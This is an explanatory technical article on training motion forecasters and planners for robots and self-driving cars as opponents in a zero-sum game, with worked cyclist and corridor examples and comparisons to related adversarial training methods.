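# Forecasting and planning as a two-player zero-sum game

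## Forecasts, plans and the reason to make them opponents

Forecasting and planning as a two-player zero-sum game is a way of training robots and self-driving cars to move safely around people. A forecaster predicts how nearby people and vehicles will move, either as a single outcome or as a probability distribution over several. A planner chooses the robot's own motion. Engineers normally train the forecaster to be accurate and have the planner work from its output. In the game, they train the two as opponents. The forecaster scores higher when its output makes the robot's plan perform worse, within limits, and the planner scores higher when it makes the plan perform better. Kedia, Dan and Choudhury (2023) developed the idea for robots moving among pedestrians in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Joint Forecasting and Planning*.

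Dangerous behaviour is rare in recordings of traffic and crowds, so a forecaster that imitates the recordings gives it little weight. But a robot that guards against every danger it cannot rule out may hardly move. Making the forecaster and planner opponents in a game is a response to both problems.

### The usual pipeline

Many self-driving systems divide the work into modules. Perception estimates where everything is, prediction forecasts where other road users will go, and planning picks a path for the car. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) report that modular designs remain popular despite progress in end-to-end learning, because engineers find them easier to interpret, validate and develop.

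The forecaster is trained on recorded scenes, each of which pairs a context (the recent movements of everyone present and the layout of the place) with what the people did next. A maximum-likelihood forecaster has parameters that make the recorded motions as probable as possible; in practice, training maximises their average log-probability. The planner then looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost. A plan's expected cost is the average of its costs under the forecast motions, weighted by the probability of each motion. The cost combines collisions, inconvenience to others and departures from the intended path in one number. Kedia and colleagues call this pairing of forecaster and planner the "industry standard".

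A small invented example makes the arithmetic visible. A car is following a cyclist, who will either stay in lane or veer into the car's path. In the data, cyclists veer in one such scene out of a hundred. The car has three plans, with these costs:

| The car's plan | Cyclist stays in lane | Cyclist veers |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the lane | 0 | 10 |
| Nudge away | 1 | 6 |
| Stay behind | 4 | 4 |

If the probability of veering is 0.01, holding the lane has an expected cost of 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The expected cost is 1.05 for nudging away and 4 for staying behind, so the planner holds the lane.

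Some planners don't use the 0.01. Bouzidi and colleagues tested one that uses only the most probable path of each road user, a common design because it is simple and fast and can replan often. It would plan as if the cyclist were certain to stay in lane. They compared it with a contingency planner, which keeps separate plans ready for several possible futures and delays committing to one. In 50 simulated scenes chosen for close interaction, the single-path planner collided in 10 to 18 per cent, depending on the forecaster, and the contingency planner in 2 to 8 per cent. Each scene accounts for two percentage points, so small differences mean little. But the single-path planner still collided in 12 per cent of scenes when its forecast was a replay of what the other road users actually did. Forecasting errors therefore don't explain every crash, and better planning with existing forecasts may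 prevent some of them.

### Two weaknesses of likelihood training

Kedia and colleagues make two complaints about the standard pairing. The first is that frequent events dominate the likelihood, so training gives little weight to rare ones, however harmful they are. Suppose the forecaster assigns a probability of 0.001 to veering, the only dangerous event in the scene, when the true probability is 0.01. This tenfold underestimate lowers its average log-likelihood by about 0.014, regardless of how severe a collision would be.

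With the costs in the table, the mistake is harmless because a planner that minimises expected cost would hold the lane even with a perfect forecast. A bold plan is therefore not always the forecaster's fault. If the top right-hand entry were 1,000 instead of 10, the true expected costs would be 10 for holding the lane and 1.05 for nudging away. The faulty forecast would put them at 1.000 and 1.005, so the car would hold its lane even though nudging away had a much lower true expected cost.

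More data helps less than one might hope. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) explain this using the gradient, the average over a batch of examples that determines which way a training algorithm adjusts a neural network. If ordinary scenes contribute nothing to the gradient on average, they add only noise. Under a further independence assumption, the variance of a gradient estimated from all the data is at least 1/*p* times the variance of one estimated from the rare events alone, where *p* is the probability of a rare event. That factor is a hundred for the cyclist and a million for one-in-a-million events. Ordinary scenes do shape a likelihood gradient, so the theorem fits learning about hazards better than it fits forecasting as a whole. Liu and Feng add that false alarms make the car overcautious and missed hazards can cause accidents.

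The other complaint is that a small forecasting error can become a large planning error. Stating it takes two measures of how far apart two probability distributions are. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) of a true distribution *P* from a forecast *Q* is

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)],

summed over the possible outcomes *x*. It is zero when the two agree, and it is not symmetric: swapping *P* and *Q* generally gives a different number. Maximising likelihood amounts to minimising this quantity, with the observed behaviour as *P*. Total variation distance is simpler. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, and it bears directly on cost: if costs run from zero to some maximum, the expected cost of a fixed plan under *P* and under *Q* can differ by at most the total variation distance times that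 maximum.

By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. Even a small divergence of 0.02 therefore allows a total variation distance of √0.01 = 0.1, and an error in expected cost of up to a tenth of the maximum. For the cyclist the maximum is 10, so the error could reach 1, slightly more than the gap of 0.95 between holding the lane and nudging away. The square root also makes the problem harder to train away, since halving the bound on the error means cutting the divergence to a quarter.

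This is only an upper bound, and the actual error can be much smaller. In the case above, where the forecast probability is 0.001 and the true probability is 0.01, the divergence is 0.014. Pinsker's inequality would allow an error of 0.84 in the expected cost of holding the lane, but the actual error is 0.09. The remaining valid complaint is that KL divergence does not distinguish errors about a motion that would hurt someone from errors about one that makes no difference to the plan.

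Experiments have given mixed results on whether better forecasts improve driving. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that standard benchmarks usually score prediction in isolation from the planner that will use it. Bouzidi and colleagues tested the two together, comparing a forecaster with a version that had 86 per cent fewer parameters. The smaller version was slightly less accurate on the standard test, with an average error of 0.64 metres against 0.60, but it drove better with the contingency planner, scoring 0.850 against 0.818 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much cruder forecasts did make driving worse, as extrapolation from current speed and heading scored 0.748.

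The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the self-driving company Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained likelihood-based models of increasing size on 447,000 hours of human driving. They then briefly retrained each model to drive a simulated car in a closed loop, where the car's actions changed what happened next. Failures fell steadily as the computing power used for the original training rose. The researchers attribute the contrast with earlier work to varying scale while keeping the architecture fixed.

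That result is a reason to doubt that likelihood training is a dead end. It is less direct evidence about the cyclist. Waymo's models became better drivers overall, but the result doesn't show how they would treat a one-in-a-hundred swerve. A run counted as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, so the drop in failures may partly reflect a pace closer to the human's. The planner was also the forecaster itself, retrained, whereas the standard pipeline passes forecasts to a separate module.

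### Guarding against everything reachable

The opposite policy ignores probabilities. Engineers compute another road user's forward reachable set. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) defines this as all the states the road user could reach at some future time under any possible sequence of controls. The planner then keeps the car clear of the whole set. A milder variant lets the car react as events unfold, and counts a situation as unsafe only if the other road user could force a collision whatever the car did.

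For the table, a planner of this kind considers only the largest entry in each row, which is 10 for holding the lane, 6 for nudging away and 4 for staying behind. It chooses the smallest of these, so the car stays behind the cyclist. Because the cyclist could always veer in the next few seconds, the planner keeps making the same choice and the car is stuck behind the bicycle perpetually, as Kedia and colleagues describe.

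*Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (2017) describes a collision-warning method for city driving below 35 miles per hour that checks whether any object lies within the car's own reachable set for the next half second. At higher speeds, that set becomes so large that the system interferes too much. Much of this caution is also unnecessary, according to *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022), because the car will soon see more and can respond to what the other party actually does. Planning around the full reachable set may still be the right fallback for a car that loses its sensors after making a plan, since it will see nothing more.

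A robot is called frozen when it guards against so much that it stops making progress. The term goes back to Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause's 2010 conference paper *Unfreezing the Robot*, which described planners that judge every way forward unsafe once a scene becomes complex enough, and then either stop or make needless evasive movements. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) extends the term to a self-driving car that creeps across an intersection without stopping completely, and *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of guide robots for blind people, still treats freezing as an open problem.

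Trautman and Krause did not blame pessimistic forecasts, however. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argued that a robot can freeze even when it knows everyone's future path. If a fixed space holds enough people and the planner treats their paths as settled, no acceptable route remains. People get through crowds because they make room for one another, and a planner that ignores this will find no gap. Trautman tested the argument over 488 runs in a university cafeteria, where a planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one.

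A robot can freeze for at least two reasons, and Kedia and colleagues address one of them, excessive pessimism about what people might do. Limiting that pessimism should help the car behind the cyclist, but it would help a robot in a packed cafeteria much less if its forecasts don't include people stepping aside.

### The same choice as a game

Game theory lets us describe the worst-case policy compactly and, later, soften it. In a zero-sum game, one player gains whatever the other loses, so a single table of numbers is enough for both. The cyclist table becomes such a game when the planner picks the row to minimize the cost and an opponent picks the column to maximize it.

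If the planner commits first and the opponent sees its choice, the planner should find the worst entry in each row and choose the row where that entry is smallest. This gives the minimax value, here 4. Now suppose the opponent commits first and the planner sees its choice. If the opponent picks "stays", the planner holds the lane and the entry is 0; if it picks "veers", the planner stays behind and the entry is 4. The opponent does best with "veers", so the maximin value is also 4. Maximin can never exceed minimax, because whoever moves second knows the other's choice. Leung and colleagues give the other road user this advantage in their worst-case game by letting it respond to the car's controls.

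When the two values are equal, the game has a saddle point, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. In the table, it is "stay behind" against "veers". If the cyclist veers, the car loses 4 by staying behind, compared with 6 and 10 under its other plans. If the car stays behind, its loss is 4 whatever the cyclist does. Any pair of strategies with this property is called an equilibrium, which in a zero-sum game is the same thing as a saddle point.

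The unrestricted game therefore leads to the frozen robot, because the opponent can choose a one-in-a-hundred event every time without penalty. Neither this game nor the likely forecast ever leads to the middle row, nudging away, although that is roughly what people do. Kedia and colleagues observe that drivers leave their lane to give a cyclist space, even though the cyclist will probably ride straight on. They propose keeping the opponent but requiring its forecasts to stay within a set distance of observed behaviour. The opponent then scores only by making the planner's cost exceed that of a human demonstrator facing the same forecast.

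## Scoring the planner against a demonstrator

Kedia and colleagues start from recordings in which somebody competent played the robot's part. In each recording, *φ* is the context, *h* is what the other people went on to do, and *r* is the motion of the demonstrator, the human or expert policy in the robot's place. A known function *c*(*r*, *h*) gives the cost of the two motions together. The planner produces its own motion, *r′*, and should cost no more than the demonstrator. The quantity to make small is

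E[*c*(*r′*, *h*)] − E[*c*(*r*, *h*)],

where E is an average over the recorded scenes. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, call a difference of this kind the imitation gap.

A finite set of recordings contains few swerves, so a planner could have a small gap on them and still be unprepared for one. The game therefore replaces the recorded *h* with a forecast *h′* that an opponent chooses:

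max over forecasters, min over planners, of E[*c*(*r′*, *h′*) − *c*(*r*, *h′*)],

with the forecasts kept, on average, within a KL divergence *δ* of observed behaviour. The difference in brackets is the relative payoff. Its second term is hypothetical: it is what the recorded plan would have cost if the other people had moved as forecast. The same forecast enters both terms, so a disaster that costs every driver the same earns the forecaster nothing.

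### The cyclist and a driver who nudges

Suppose the recorded driver nudges away from the cyclist. Subtracting the nudging row from every row of the earlier cost table gives the relative payoffs:

| The car's plan | Cyclist stays in lane | Cyclist veers |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the lane | −1 | 4 |
| Nudge away | 0 | 0 |
| Stay behind | 3 | −2 |

Under absolute cost, an unrestricted adversary made veering certain, and the planner stayed behind. In the new table, that is a bad choice for the adversary. The planner would still stay behind, at a cost of 4, while the demonstrator's nudge costs 6, so the adversary would score 4 − 6 = −2.

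Let *q* be the forecast probability of veering. Relative to the demonstrator, holding the lane scores −(1 − *q*) + 4*q* = 5*q* − 1, and staying behind scores 3(1 − *q*) − 2*q* = 3 − 5*q*, where lower is better. The planner beats the demonstrator by holding the lane if *q* is below 0.2, and by staying behind if *q* is above 0.6. From 0.2 to 0.6, no plan does better than nudging, so the forecaster gets zero, its best possible result. The planner has to nudge, because every other plan or mixture of plans does worse than the demonstrator against some forecast. The value of the game is zero, and the equilibrium forecasts are exactly those that make nudging optimal.

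This calculation leaves out the distance limit. The true rate of veering in the example is 0.01, so the limit must be loose enough to allow a forecast of 0.2. Otherwise, holding the lane scores better than the demonstrator under every permitted forecast, and the planner learns nothing about guarding.

Research on offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from logged experience without further trials, also supports relative scoring. In *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) set a learner against an adversary that picks pessimistic estimates of the value of the learner's actions. They proved that if the adversary scores the learner relative to the policy that collected the data, the learner ends up no worse than that policy, however strong the pessimism. The proof assumes that the learner can represent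 the data-collecting policy and that the adversary can represent the true values. Absolute scoring gives the same guarantee only when the strength of the pessimism is well chosen. In one of their benchmark tasks, the relative method beat the data-collecting policy over a thousandfold range of strengths, while the absolute method did so only in a narrow range. This matters for driving, where engineers can't safely find the right strength by trial and error on the road, although an adversary that distorts value estimates is quite different from one that controls how pedestrians move.

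Two driving systems nevertheless keep absolute scoring. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), the attacker tries to minimise the driver's own return. The adversary in *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) minimises a utility that trades the car's progress against its safety. That system uses a reference planner only as a constraint, keeping the trained planner close to it so that ordinary driving doesn't deteriorate.

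### Learning a forecast instead of a cost

Inverse optimal control infers the objective behind observed behaviour. Kedia and colleagues cite *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), in which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues tracked 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers for twelve weeks. From the routes, they estimated how undesirable the drivers found each kind of road and turn.

In the forecasting game, the cost function is known and the forecast is the unknown. Any forecast assigns an expected cost to every plan, so choosing a forecast amounts to choosing a cost function over plans. If the probability of veering is 0.01, a driver who nudges looks wasteful, because holding the lane has a much lower expected cost. At a probability of 0.3, the driver looks sensible, because nudging has an expected cost of 2.5 and holding the lane has an expected cost of 3. Kedia and colleagues want the forecast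 under which the driver's choice makes sense. They assume that people plan for things that could happen as well as things that probably will.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, had already learned beliefs from behaviour in a different setting. They assumed that people act sensibly given their beliefs about how a machine responds to its controls, and fitted those beliefs to people's actions on tasks with known goals. When twelve people played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, the fitted beliefs explained their actions better than the game's real physics did.

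Behaviour rarely has just one explanation. Ziebart and colleagues point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any route optimal. Reddy and colleagues found that if they watched a person on only one task, they could explain every action by assuming the person believed it would lead to the best possible next state. They narrowed the possible explanations by using several tasks and by keeping the beliefs close to the real physics. The cyclist example has the same ambiguity, because forecasts from 0.2 to 0.6 explain the nudge equally well. A penalty for leaving the data helps to resolve it in a similar way, by favouring the lowest forecast, 0.2.

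If the planner can copy the demonstrator, it can always secure a payoff of zero, so the value of the game is never positive. The value is zero when some permitted forecast explains the demonstrator's plan by making it the best one available. If no such forecast exists, the planner can beat the demonstrator whatever the forecaster does, and the value is negative.

Swamy and colleagues study a game whose value is always zero if the learner can copy the expert. Their adversary doesn't know the true reward, so it picks any function from a large class to score the learner's behaviour against the expert's. The class contains the negative of every function in it, so an adversary facing a negative score can switch signs and make it positive. The planner in Kedia and colleagues' game can sometimes do better than its demonstrator because no forecast of the cyclist's motion reverses the sign of every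 cost in the table.

### The two losses and the training loop

Each player has a loss, a number that training tries to lower. In round *i*, the planner's loss is

E[*c*(*r′*, *h′ᵢ*) − *c*(*r*, *h′ᵢ*)],

where *h′ᵢ* is the forecast made at the start of the round. The forecaster's loss is

E[*c*(*r*, *h′*) − *c*(*r′ᵢ*, *h′*)] − *λ* E[ln *F*(*h* | *φ*)],

where *r′ᵢ* is the plan made at the start of the round and *F*(*h* | *φ*) is the probability that the forecaster gives to what people actually did. The first part is the relative payoff with its sign reversed, so lowering it makes the planner do worse against the demonstrator. The second part is the ordinary maximum-likelihood loss. Its weight, the multiplier *λ*, takes the place of the explicit limit *δ*.

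The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with a maximum-likelihood forecaster.
2. Start with a planner that minimises expected cost against that forecaster.
3. Run both on the recorded scenes. For each scene, store the forecast and the plan beside the recorded motions.
4. Adjust the planner's parameters by one gradient step that lowers its loss, using the stored forecasts.
5. Adjust the forecaster's parameters by one gradient step that lowers its loss, using the stored plans.
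6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for *N* rounds, then return the latest forecaster and planner.

Kedia and colleagues treat the gradient steps as a form of no-regret learning, which under suitable conditions leads to an approximate equilibrium.

The planner's parameters don't affect the demonstrator's cost, *c*(*r*, *h′ᵢ*), so that term drops out of the planner's gradient. The planner learns to keep its own cost low against the forecasts it receives. The demonstrator affects the planner only through the forecaster, which gains nothing by forecasting a hazard that the recorded plan handles no better than the planner's own plan does.

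In the cyclist calculation, the planner chose one plan against the whole distribution, but in the equations it receives a single motion drawn from the forecast and plans as though that motion were certain. Such a planner would hold the lane whenever the draw was "stays" and stay behind whenever it was "veers", beating the demonstrator by 1 or by 2. It would never nudge, and the forecaster's best choice would be to predict that the cyclist rides straight on.

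This problem is less severe in practice for two reasons. The forecaster's loss holds the plan fixed while the forecast varies, so it gives the planner no credit for reacting to the sampled forecast. Real motion also varies continuously, so a single forecast of a small drift towards the car might be enough to justify a nudge. Kedia and colleagues used one forecast path per person in their work on recorded pedestrians.

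The cost function used for crowds is also narrower than the general one, since it covers only collisions. Let *d* be the gap between two bodies, negative if they overlap, and let *ε* be a safety margin. The cost at each moment is 0 if *d* exceeds *ε*, (*d* − *ε*)²/(2*ε*) if *d* is between 0 and *ε*, and *ε*/2 − *d* if the bodies overlap. With a margin of one metre, a gap of half a metre has a cost of 0.125 and an overlap of half a metre has a cost of 1. The total is the sum over the planned path, counting only the person with the highest cost when there are several.

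The cost function leaves out progress because the destinations of recorded pedestrians are often unknown, so it would not penalize the planner for staying behind the cyclist. The planner learns to make progress by imitating recorded motion, in a separate part of its training. Any pressure against a frozen robot therefore has to come largely from the imitation, not from the relative payoff alone.

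### Demonstrators who set a poor standard

A relative payoff of zero means that the planner does as well as the demonstrator, which may not be very well. In the cyclist example, each of the three plans is the best response to some forecast, so without a distance limit the planner ends up copying whichever one the demonstrator chose:

| Demonstrator's plan | Veering probabilities that justify it | Planner's plan at equilibrium |
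|---|---|---|
| Hold the lane | 0 to 0.2 | Hold the lane |
| Nudge away | 0.2 to 0.6 | Nudge away |
| Stay behind | 0.6 to 1 | Stay behind |

If the demonstrator recklessly holds the lane, the forecaster loses by predicting danger. A forecast of certain veering would give the demonstrator a cost of 10 and a planner that stayed behind a cost of only 4, so the forecaster now does best by predicting little danger.

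Real recordings include several kinds of driver. If half the drivers hold the lane and half nudge, the demonstrator's average cost is 0.5 when the cyclist stays and 8 when the cyclist veers. The only equilibrium forecast is then 0.2, at which the two plans have the same expected cost, and the planner has to hold the lane exactly half the time, so it is reckless as often as the recorded drivers are.

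In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) measured how much drivers differ in their aversion to risk. Ten people in a simulator followed an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. The researchers modelled each person as guarding against the worst probability distribution in some set, and inferred that set from about a minute of driving. The results ranged from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral. A driver whose set extended to a veering probability of 0.3 would nudge when facing the cyclist, while a risk-neutral driver who knew the true rate would hold the lane. Pooling these two drivers' recordings would give the planner a standard that matches neither of them.

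The same weakness appeared in earlier work on learning from experts. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire observed that a method designed to match an expert guarantees that the learner will do almost as well as the expert, but also "almost as badly". They instead used a zero-sum game that scores the learner relative to the expert, and assumed the learner knows which features of a situation are good and which are bad, though not how much each matters. If another policy is better than the expert's on every feature, the learner can outdo the expert whatever the weights are. They also showed that the game can be run without an expert by setting the expert's score to zero, which turns it back into absolute worst-case planning.

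Kedia and colleagues' planner can also improve on a demonstrator, but mostly on one who is too cautious. Suppose the distance limit allows veering probabilities up to 0.1. No permitted forecast justifies staying behind, so the planner holds the lane and does better, by at least 3, than a demonstrator who stays behind. The planner can't improve on a demonstrator who holds the lane, because the limit always permits the observed distribution, and at the observed veering rate of 0.01 holding the lane is the lowest-cost plan. The distance limit therefore can't correct a driver who takes a risk that lowers cost on average. If that risk is unacceptable, the fault lies in the cost assigned to a collision or in the choice of demonstrators.

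### When the recorded plan loses its partner

A subtler problem affects even an excellent demonstrator. The imitation gap compares plans with *r* and *h* taken from the same recording. In the game, *r* still comes from the recording, but *h′* comes from a forecaster that sees only the context, so any other link between the demonstrator's motion and the pedestrian's is lost.

Suppose a pedestrian meets the demonstrator in a corridor and takes the left or right side with equal probability. The demonstrator sees which side the pedestrian takes and moves to the other. A collision has a cost of 1 and a clear pass has a cost of 0, so the demonstrator's true cost is 0. A perfectly accurate forecast gives each side a probability of one half. But the game draws the pedestrian's side from this forecast independently of the demonstrator's, so the two coincide half the time and the demonstrator appears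 to have an expected cost of 0.5.

A planner that picks a side by tossing a coin also has an expected cost of 0.5, whatever the forecast. Its relative payoff is always zero, and it forms an equilibrium with the accurate forecast. Yet it would collide with the pedestrians in the recordings half the time, an imitation gap of 0.5. A smaller distance ball doesn't help, because the forecast already equals observed behaviour. A planner that sees the draw scores better, at −0.5, because it takes the opposite side and never collides in the game. In the real corridor it also collides half the time, because the draw carries no information about the actual pedestrian.

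The size of the error is easy to write down. For an accurate forecast, and a planner whose motion depends on the context but not on the particular draw,

imitation gap = relative payoff + *G*,

where *G* is the demonstrator's expected cost after reshuffling the pairs within each context, minus its expected cost with the pairs intact. In the corridor, *G* is 0.5 − 0. Its size can't exceed the maximum cost times the total variation distance between the real pairs and the reshuffled ones, averaged over contexts. That distance is also 0.5 here, so the bound is exact. *G* will usually be positive where people avoid one another, because reshuffling creates collisions that never happened and lowers the standard for the planner. For a planner that reacts to the draw, the imitation gap is larger again by the difference between its cost against real pedestrians and its cost against the draws it saw.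 In the corridor that adds another 0.5, which turns its score of −0.5 into a gap of 0.5.

*G* is zero if the demonstrator's motion and the other people's motion are independent given the context. They are independent when either side always does the same thing in a given context, which is why the driver who always nudges caused no trouble. They are also independent when the context contains everything the two sides use to coordinate. Even without independence, *G* would be zero if the cost were the sum of one term for the robot and another for the pedestrian, but no collision cost has that form.

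Kedia and colleagues' crowd simulator probably doesn't meet these conditions exactly. The context covers two seconds of history and the forecast covers the next two. The demonstrator is a trained robot policy that chooses a new action at every step, so its later moves respond to what the simulated people did after the context ended. It can respond less in two seconds than in a long encounter, but nobody has reported the size of *G*.

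Who was reacting to whom also matters. The simulated people ignore the robot, as the pedestrian in the corridor does. If the pedestrian had given way instead, a robot that always kept left would be safe in reality, but the game would still give it a penalty of 0.5. Reshuffling removes the cooperation that Trautman found robots need in a crowded cafeteria.

Other relative games keep each action paired with the situation that prompted it. Swamy and colleagues score the expert's actions this way. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let the adversary choose a whole simulated world that fits the data, then run both the learner and a reference policy in it, so the reference reacts to what happens there. Copying the reference earns exactly zero in every simulated world, and if the real world is among the candidates, the learner does no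 worse than the reference in reality.

The paper's small example has five cells in a row. The data come from a policy that always goes left, for a reward of 0.1, while the reference policy always goes right, where the reward is 1. The adversary picks a world in which going right is rewarded, so the learner has to copy the reference policy to do as well, even though the data don't cover that side of the row.

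This approach needs a demonstrator that can respond to situations outside the recordings, which a recorded pedestrian can't do. When no reference policy is available, Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest first training one to imitate the data. If that policy reacted to other people, it could supply the responses missing from the recordings in the forecasting game, to the extent that it was accurate. Kedia and colleagues' simulator doesn't need this step, because the trained policy that supplied the demonstrations could be run again against each new forecast.

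## What the adversary controls and what it is rewarded for

In Kedia and colleagues' game, the adversary is the forecaster. It chooses how other people will move and maximises the relative payoff that the planner minimises. Other researchers use similar minimax objectives in which the adversary instead controls the record of recent events, a learned model of how the world responds to the robot, or the driving of nearby vehicles. Each version prepares the robot for a different kind of problem, so a good result with one is only weak evidence that another will work.

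### Altering the past

Agarwal, Fridovich-Keil and Chinchali (2022), in *Robust Forecasting for Robotic Control*, put the forecaster on the defending side. Their adversary tampers with the history that the forecaster reads, and the forecaster has to produce a usable forecast anyway. Let *p* be the true history, *p′* the altered one, *y* what actually happened next, and *ŷ* the forecast made from *p′*. A controller turns *ŷ* into controls *û* for the robot. If it had known *y*, it would have chosen controls *u* instead. With *C* for the control cost, the overall cost is

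*J* = *C*(*û*, *y*) − *C*(*u*, *y*) + *α*‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² − *β*‖*p* − *p′*‖².

The forecaster minimises *J* and the adversary maximises it. The difference between the two control costs is what the robot loses by acting on a forecast instead of the truth. This difference resembles the relative payoff, but the baseline is a controller with perfect foresight rather than a human demonstrator, so the forecaster can never get it below zero. The *α* term penalises inaccurate forecasts, and the *β* term penalises the adversary for large alterations.

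The controller is not a player. It uses model predictive control, choosing the controls for a whole stretch of future steps by minimising a cost over them. Here the cost rises with the squared distance from the forecast path and with the squared control effort, and the robot's state and controls must stay within fixed limits. This problem is convex, so software can calculate how the best controls would shift if the forecast changed slightly. Gradients can then pass from the control cost back through the controller to the forecaster and the adversary. Errors that spoil the robot's controls therefore carry extra weight in training, which partly addresses the complaint that likelihood training treats harmful and harmless errors alike.

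A one-number version of the game shows how much the choice of *β* matters. Suppose that a cyclist who has just drifted sideways will drift by the same amount again, and that the forecaster predicts *k* times the drift it observes. The adversary gains 1 point for each squared unit of forecasting error and loses *β* points for each squared unit of tampering. If *β* is at least 1, the forecaster can safely use the accurate rule, *k* = 1. If *β* is below 1, the adversary could push an accurate forecaster into unlimited error, and the forecaster's best choice is *k* = *β*. At *β* = 0.25, it predicts only a quarter of the drift it observes. Training against the adversary therefore teaches the forecaster to discount real evidence when *β* is low. Agarwal and colleagues set both weights by experiment, at 2 in one test and 10 in the other, and found that training was sensitive to them.

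They first trained the forecaster on squared error in the usual way. They then alternated gradient steps for the two players until the parameters settled, which took about 500 rounds in the simpler test and a slow 2,000 in the other. This could at best find a local equilibrium, a pair of settings that neither player can improve by a small change. They checked for one by examining the slope and curvature of the cost. Every local equilibrium passes this check, but so do some points that are not equilibria, because the check allows a curvature of zero.

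The simpler test used artificial time series in which each value depends on the one before it and on recent random shocks. The forecaster took 25 steps as input and predicted the next 25. It trained on 4,000 series, and the researchers then tested it on series whose shocks had five times the variance. It did 50.81 per cent better on overall cost than a forecaster trained on data with random noise added.

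The other test used data from 1,105 lane changes in a driving simulator, where pairs of volunteers had to swap lanes within 135 metres. The researchers used 500 examples for training and 100 for testing. The forecaster predicted the path of the robot's own car, and the controller followed that path. The adversary could alter only the other car's history. To test unfamiliar conditions, they held back lane changes at more than 35 metres per second (126 kilometres per hour), faster than any in the training set. On these, the forecaster trained in the game did 30.14 per cent better than the one trained with random noise. On ordinary test data, it matched a forecaster trained on the original examples alone and did slightly worse than those trained with noise or on extra examples of the same kind.

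These gains are not direct evidence of safer driving, because the control cost has no term for collisions. It measures how closely the car follows the human driver's recorded path and how hard it accelerates. The overall cost adds forecasting error.

The adversary also leaves the recorded future unchanged. If it makes a cyclist who rode straight on look about to veer, the correct answer in training is still the path the driver actually took. The forecaster therefore learns not to overreact to misleading cues, which is useful against sensor noise. In Kedia and colleagues' game, the cyclist does veer, and the planner learns to leave room. The two kinds of training could even teach a car opposite responses to a cyclist who looks about to veer.

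### Altering the model of the world

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, make the adversary a learned model of the environment. They work in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy trained inside a learned model tends to exploit the model's mistakes. The model *T* gives the probability of each next state *x′* and reward *r* after the robot takes action *a* in state *x*. The objective is

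max over policies, min over permitted models, of *V*,

where *V* is the total reward the policy can expect inside the model, with later rewards counting for less. A model is permitted if its squared total variation distance from the maximum-likelihood model, averaged over the recorded states and actions, is no more than a constant. Because that average covers only what is in the data, the constraint leaves the model free everywhere else.

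In practice, Rigter and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. The model minimises

*λV* − E[ln *T*(*x′*, *r* | *x*, *a*)],

where the average is over the recorded data. This is close to the forecaster's loss in Kedia and colleagues' game, which also adds a term for harm to a likelihood term. But *λ* multiplies the harm here, so a larger *λ* means a stronger adversary, and no demonstrator's score is subtracted from *V*.

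To lower *V*, the algorithm samples outcomes from the model and compares the value of each with the value expected under the policy for the action that led to it. It makes outcomes that are better than expected less probable and worse ones more probable. The likelihood term counteracts these changes where they conflict with the recordings.

Suppose the data contain thousands of cars nudging away from cyclists and none squeezing past them. The adversary can make squeezing past end in a crash with almost no loss in likelihood, but it has to leave the results of nudging roughly as recorded, including that the cyclist veers about one time in a hundred. This makes the robot more cautious about actions it hasn't tried, whereas Kedia and colleagues' planner is more cautious about rare things that other people do.

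The adversarial term helped on average. On twelve datasets from simulated running, hopping and walking robots, Rigter and colleagues obtained a total score of 826 with it and 694 without it. For some datasets, though, the best setting they found was *λ* = 0, which removes the adversary.

### Driving the other vehicles

An adversary can also act throughout a run, alongside the robot. Much of this work follows *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), in which an adversary pushes simulated robots off balance. At every time step, the robot's policy and the adversary observe the same state and each choose an action, and a physics simulator computes the next state from both actions. The robot receives a reward *r* and the adversary receives −*r*, so the adversary minimises the total reward that the robot maximises.

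For a two-legged walker, the adversary applies forces to the feet. Pinto and colleagues reasoned that differences between a simulator and reality, such as extra friction, affect a robot much as additional forces would, so a robot that withstands well-aimed pushes should cope with an unfamiliar floor. On four of their five tasks, policies trained against an adversary earned more reward on average than ordinarily trained ones, even with no adversary present.

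The limit on the force has a similar role to the radius in the forecasting game. If the limit is zero, the game is ordinary reinforcement learning. If it is very high, the adversary can always stop the robot from completing its task, so the robot has nothing to learn from.

In ADV-0, the system in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, the adversary controls another vehicle instead of forces. The car's driving policy maximises a total reward for progress and speed, with heavy penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, and the attacker minimises the same total. The attacker starts from a real traffic scene and generates 32 candidate trajectories for the other vehicle. It scores the car against each candidate using the car's five most recent runs in that scene, and favours the candidates that give the car the lowest scores. In the simulator,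 the car can react to the attacking vehicle, which follows the chosen trajectory whatever the car does.

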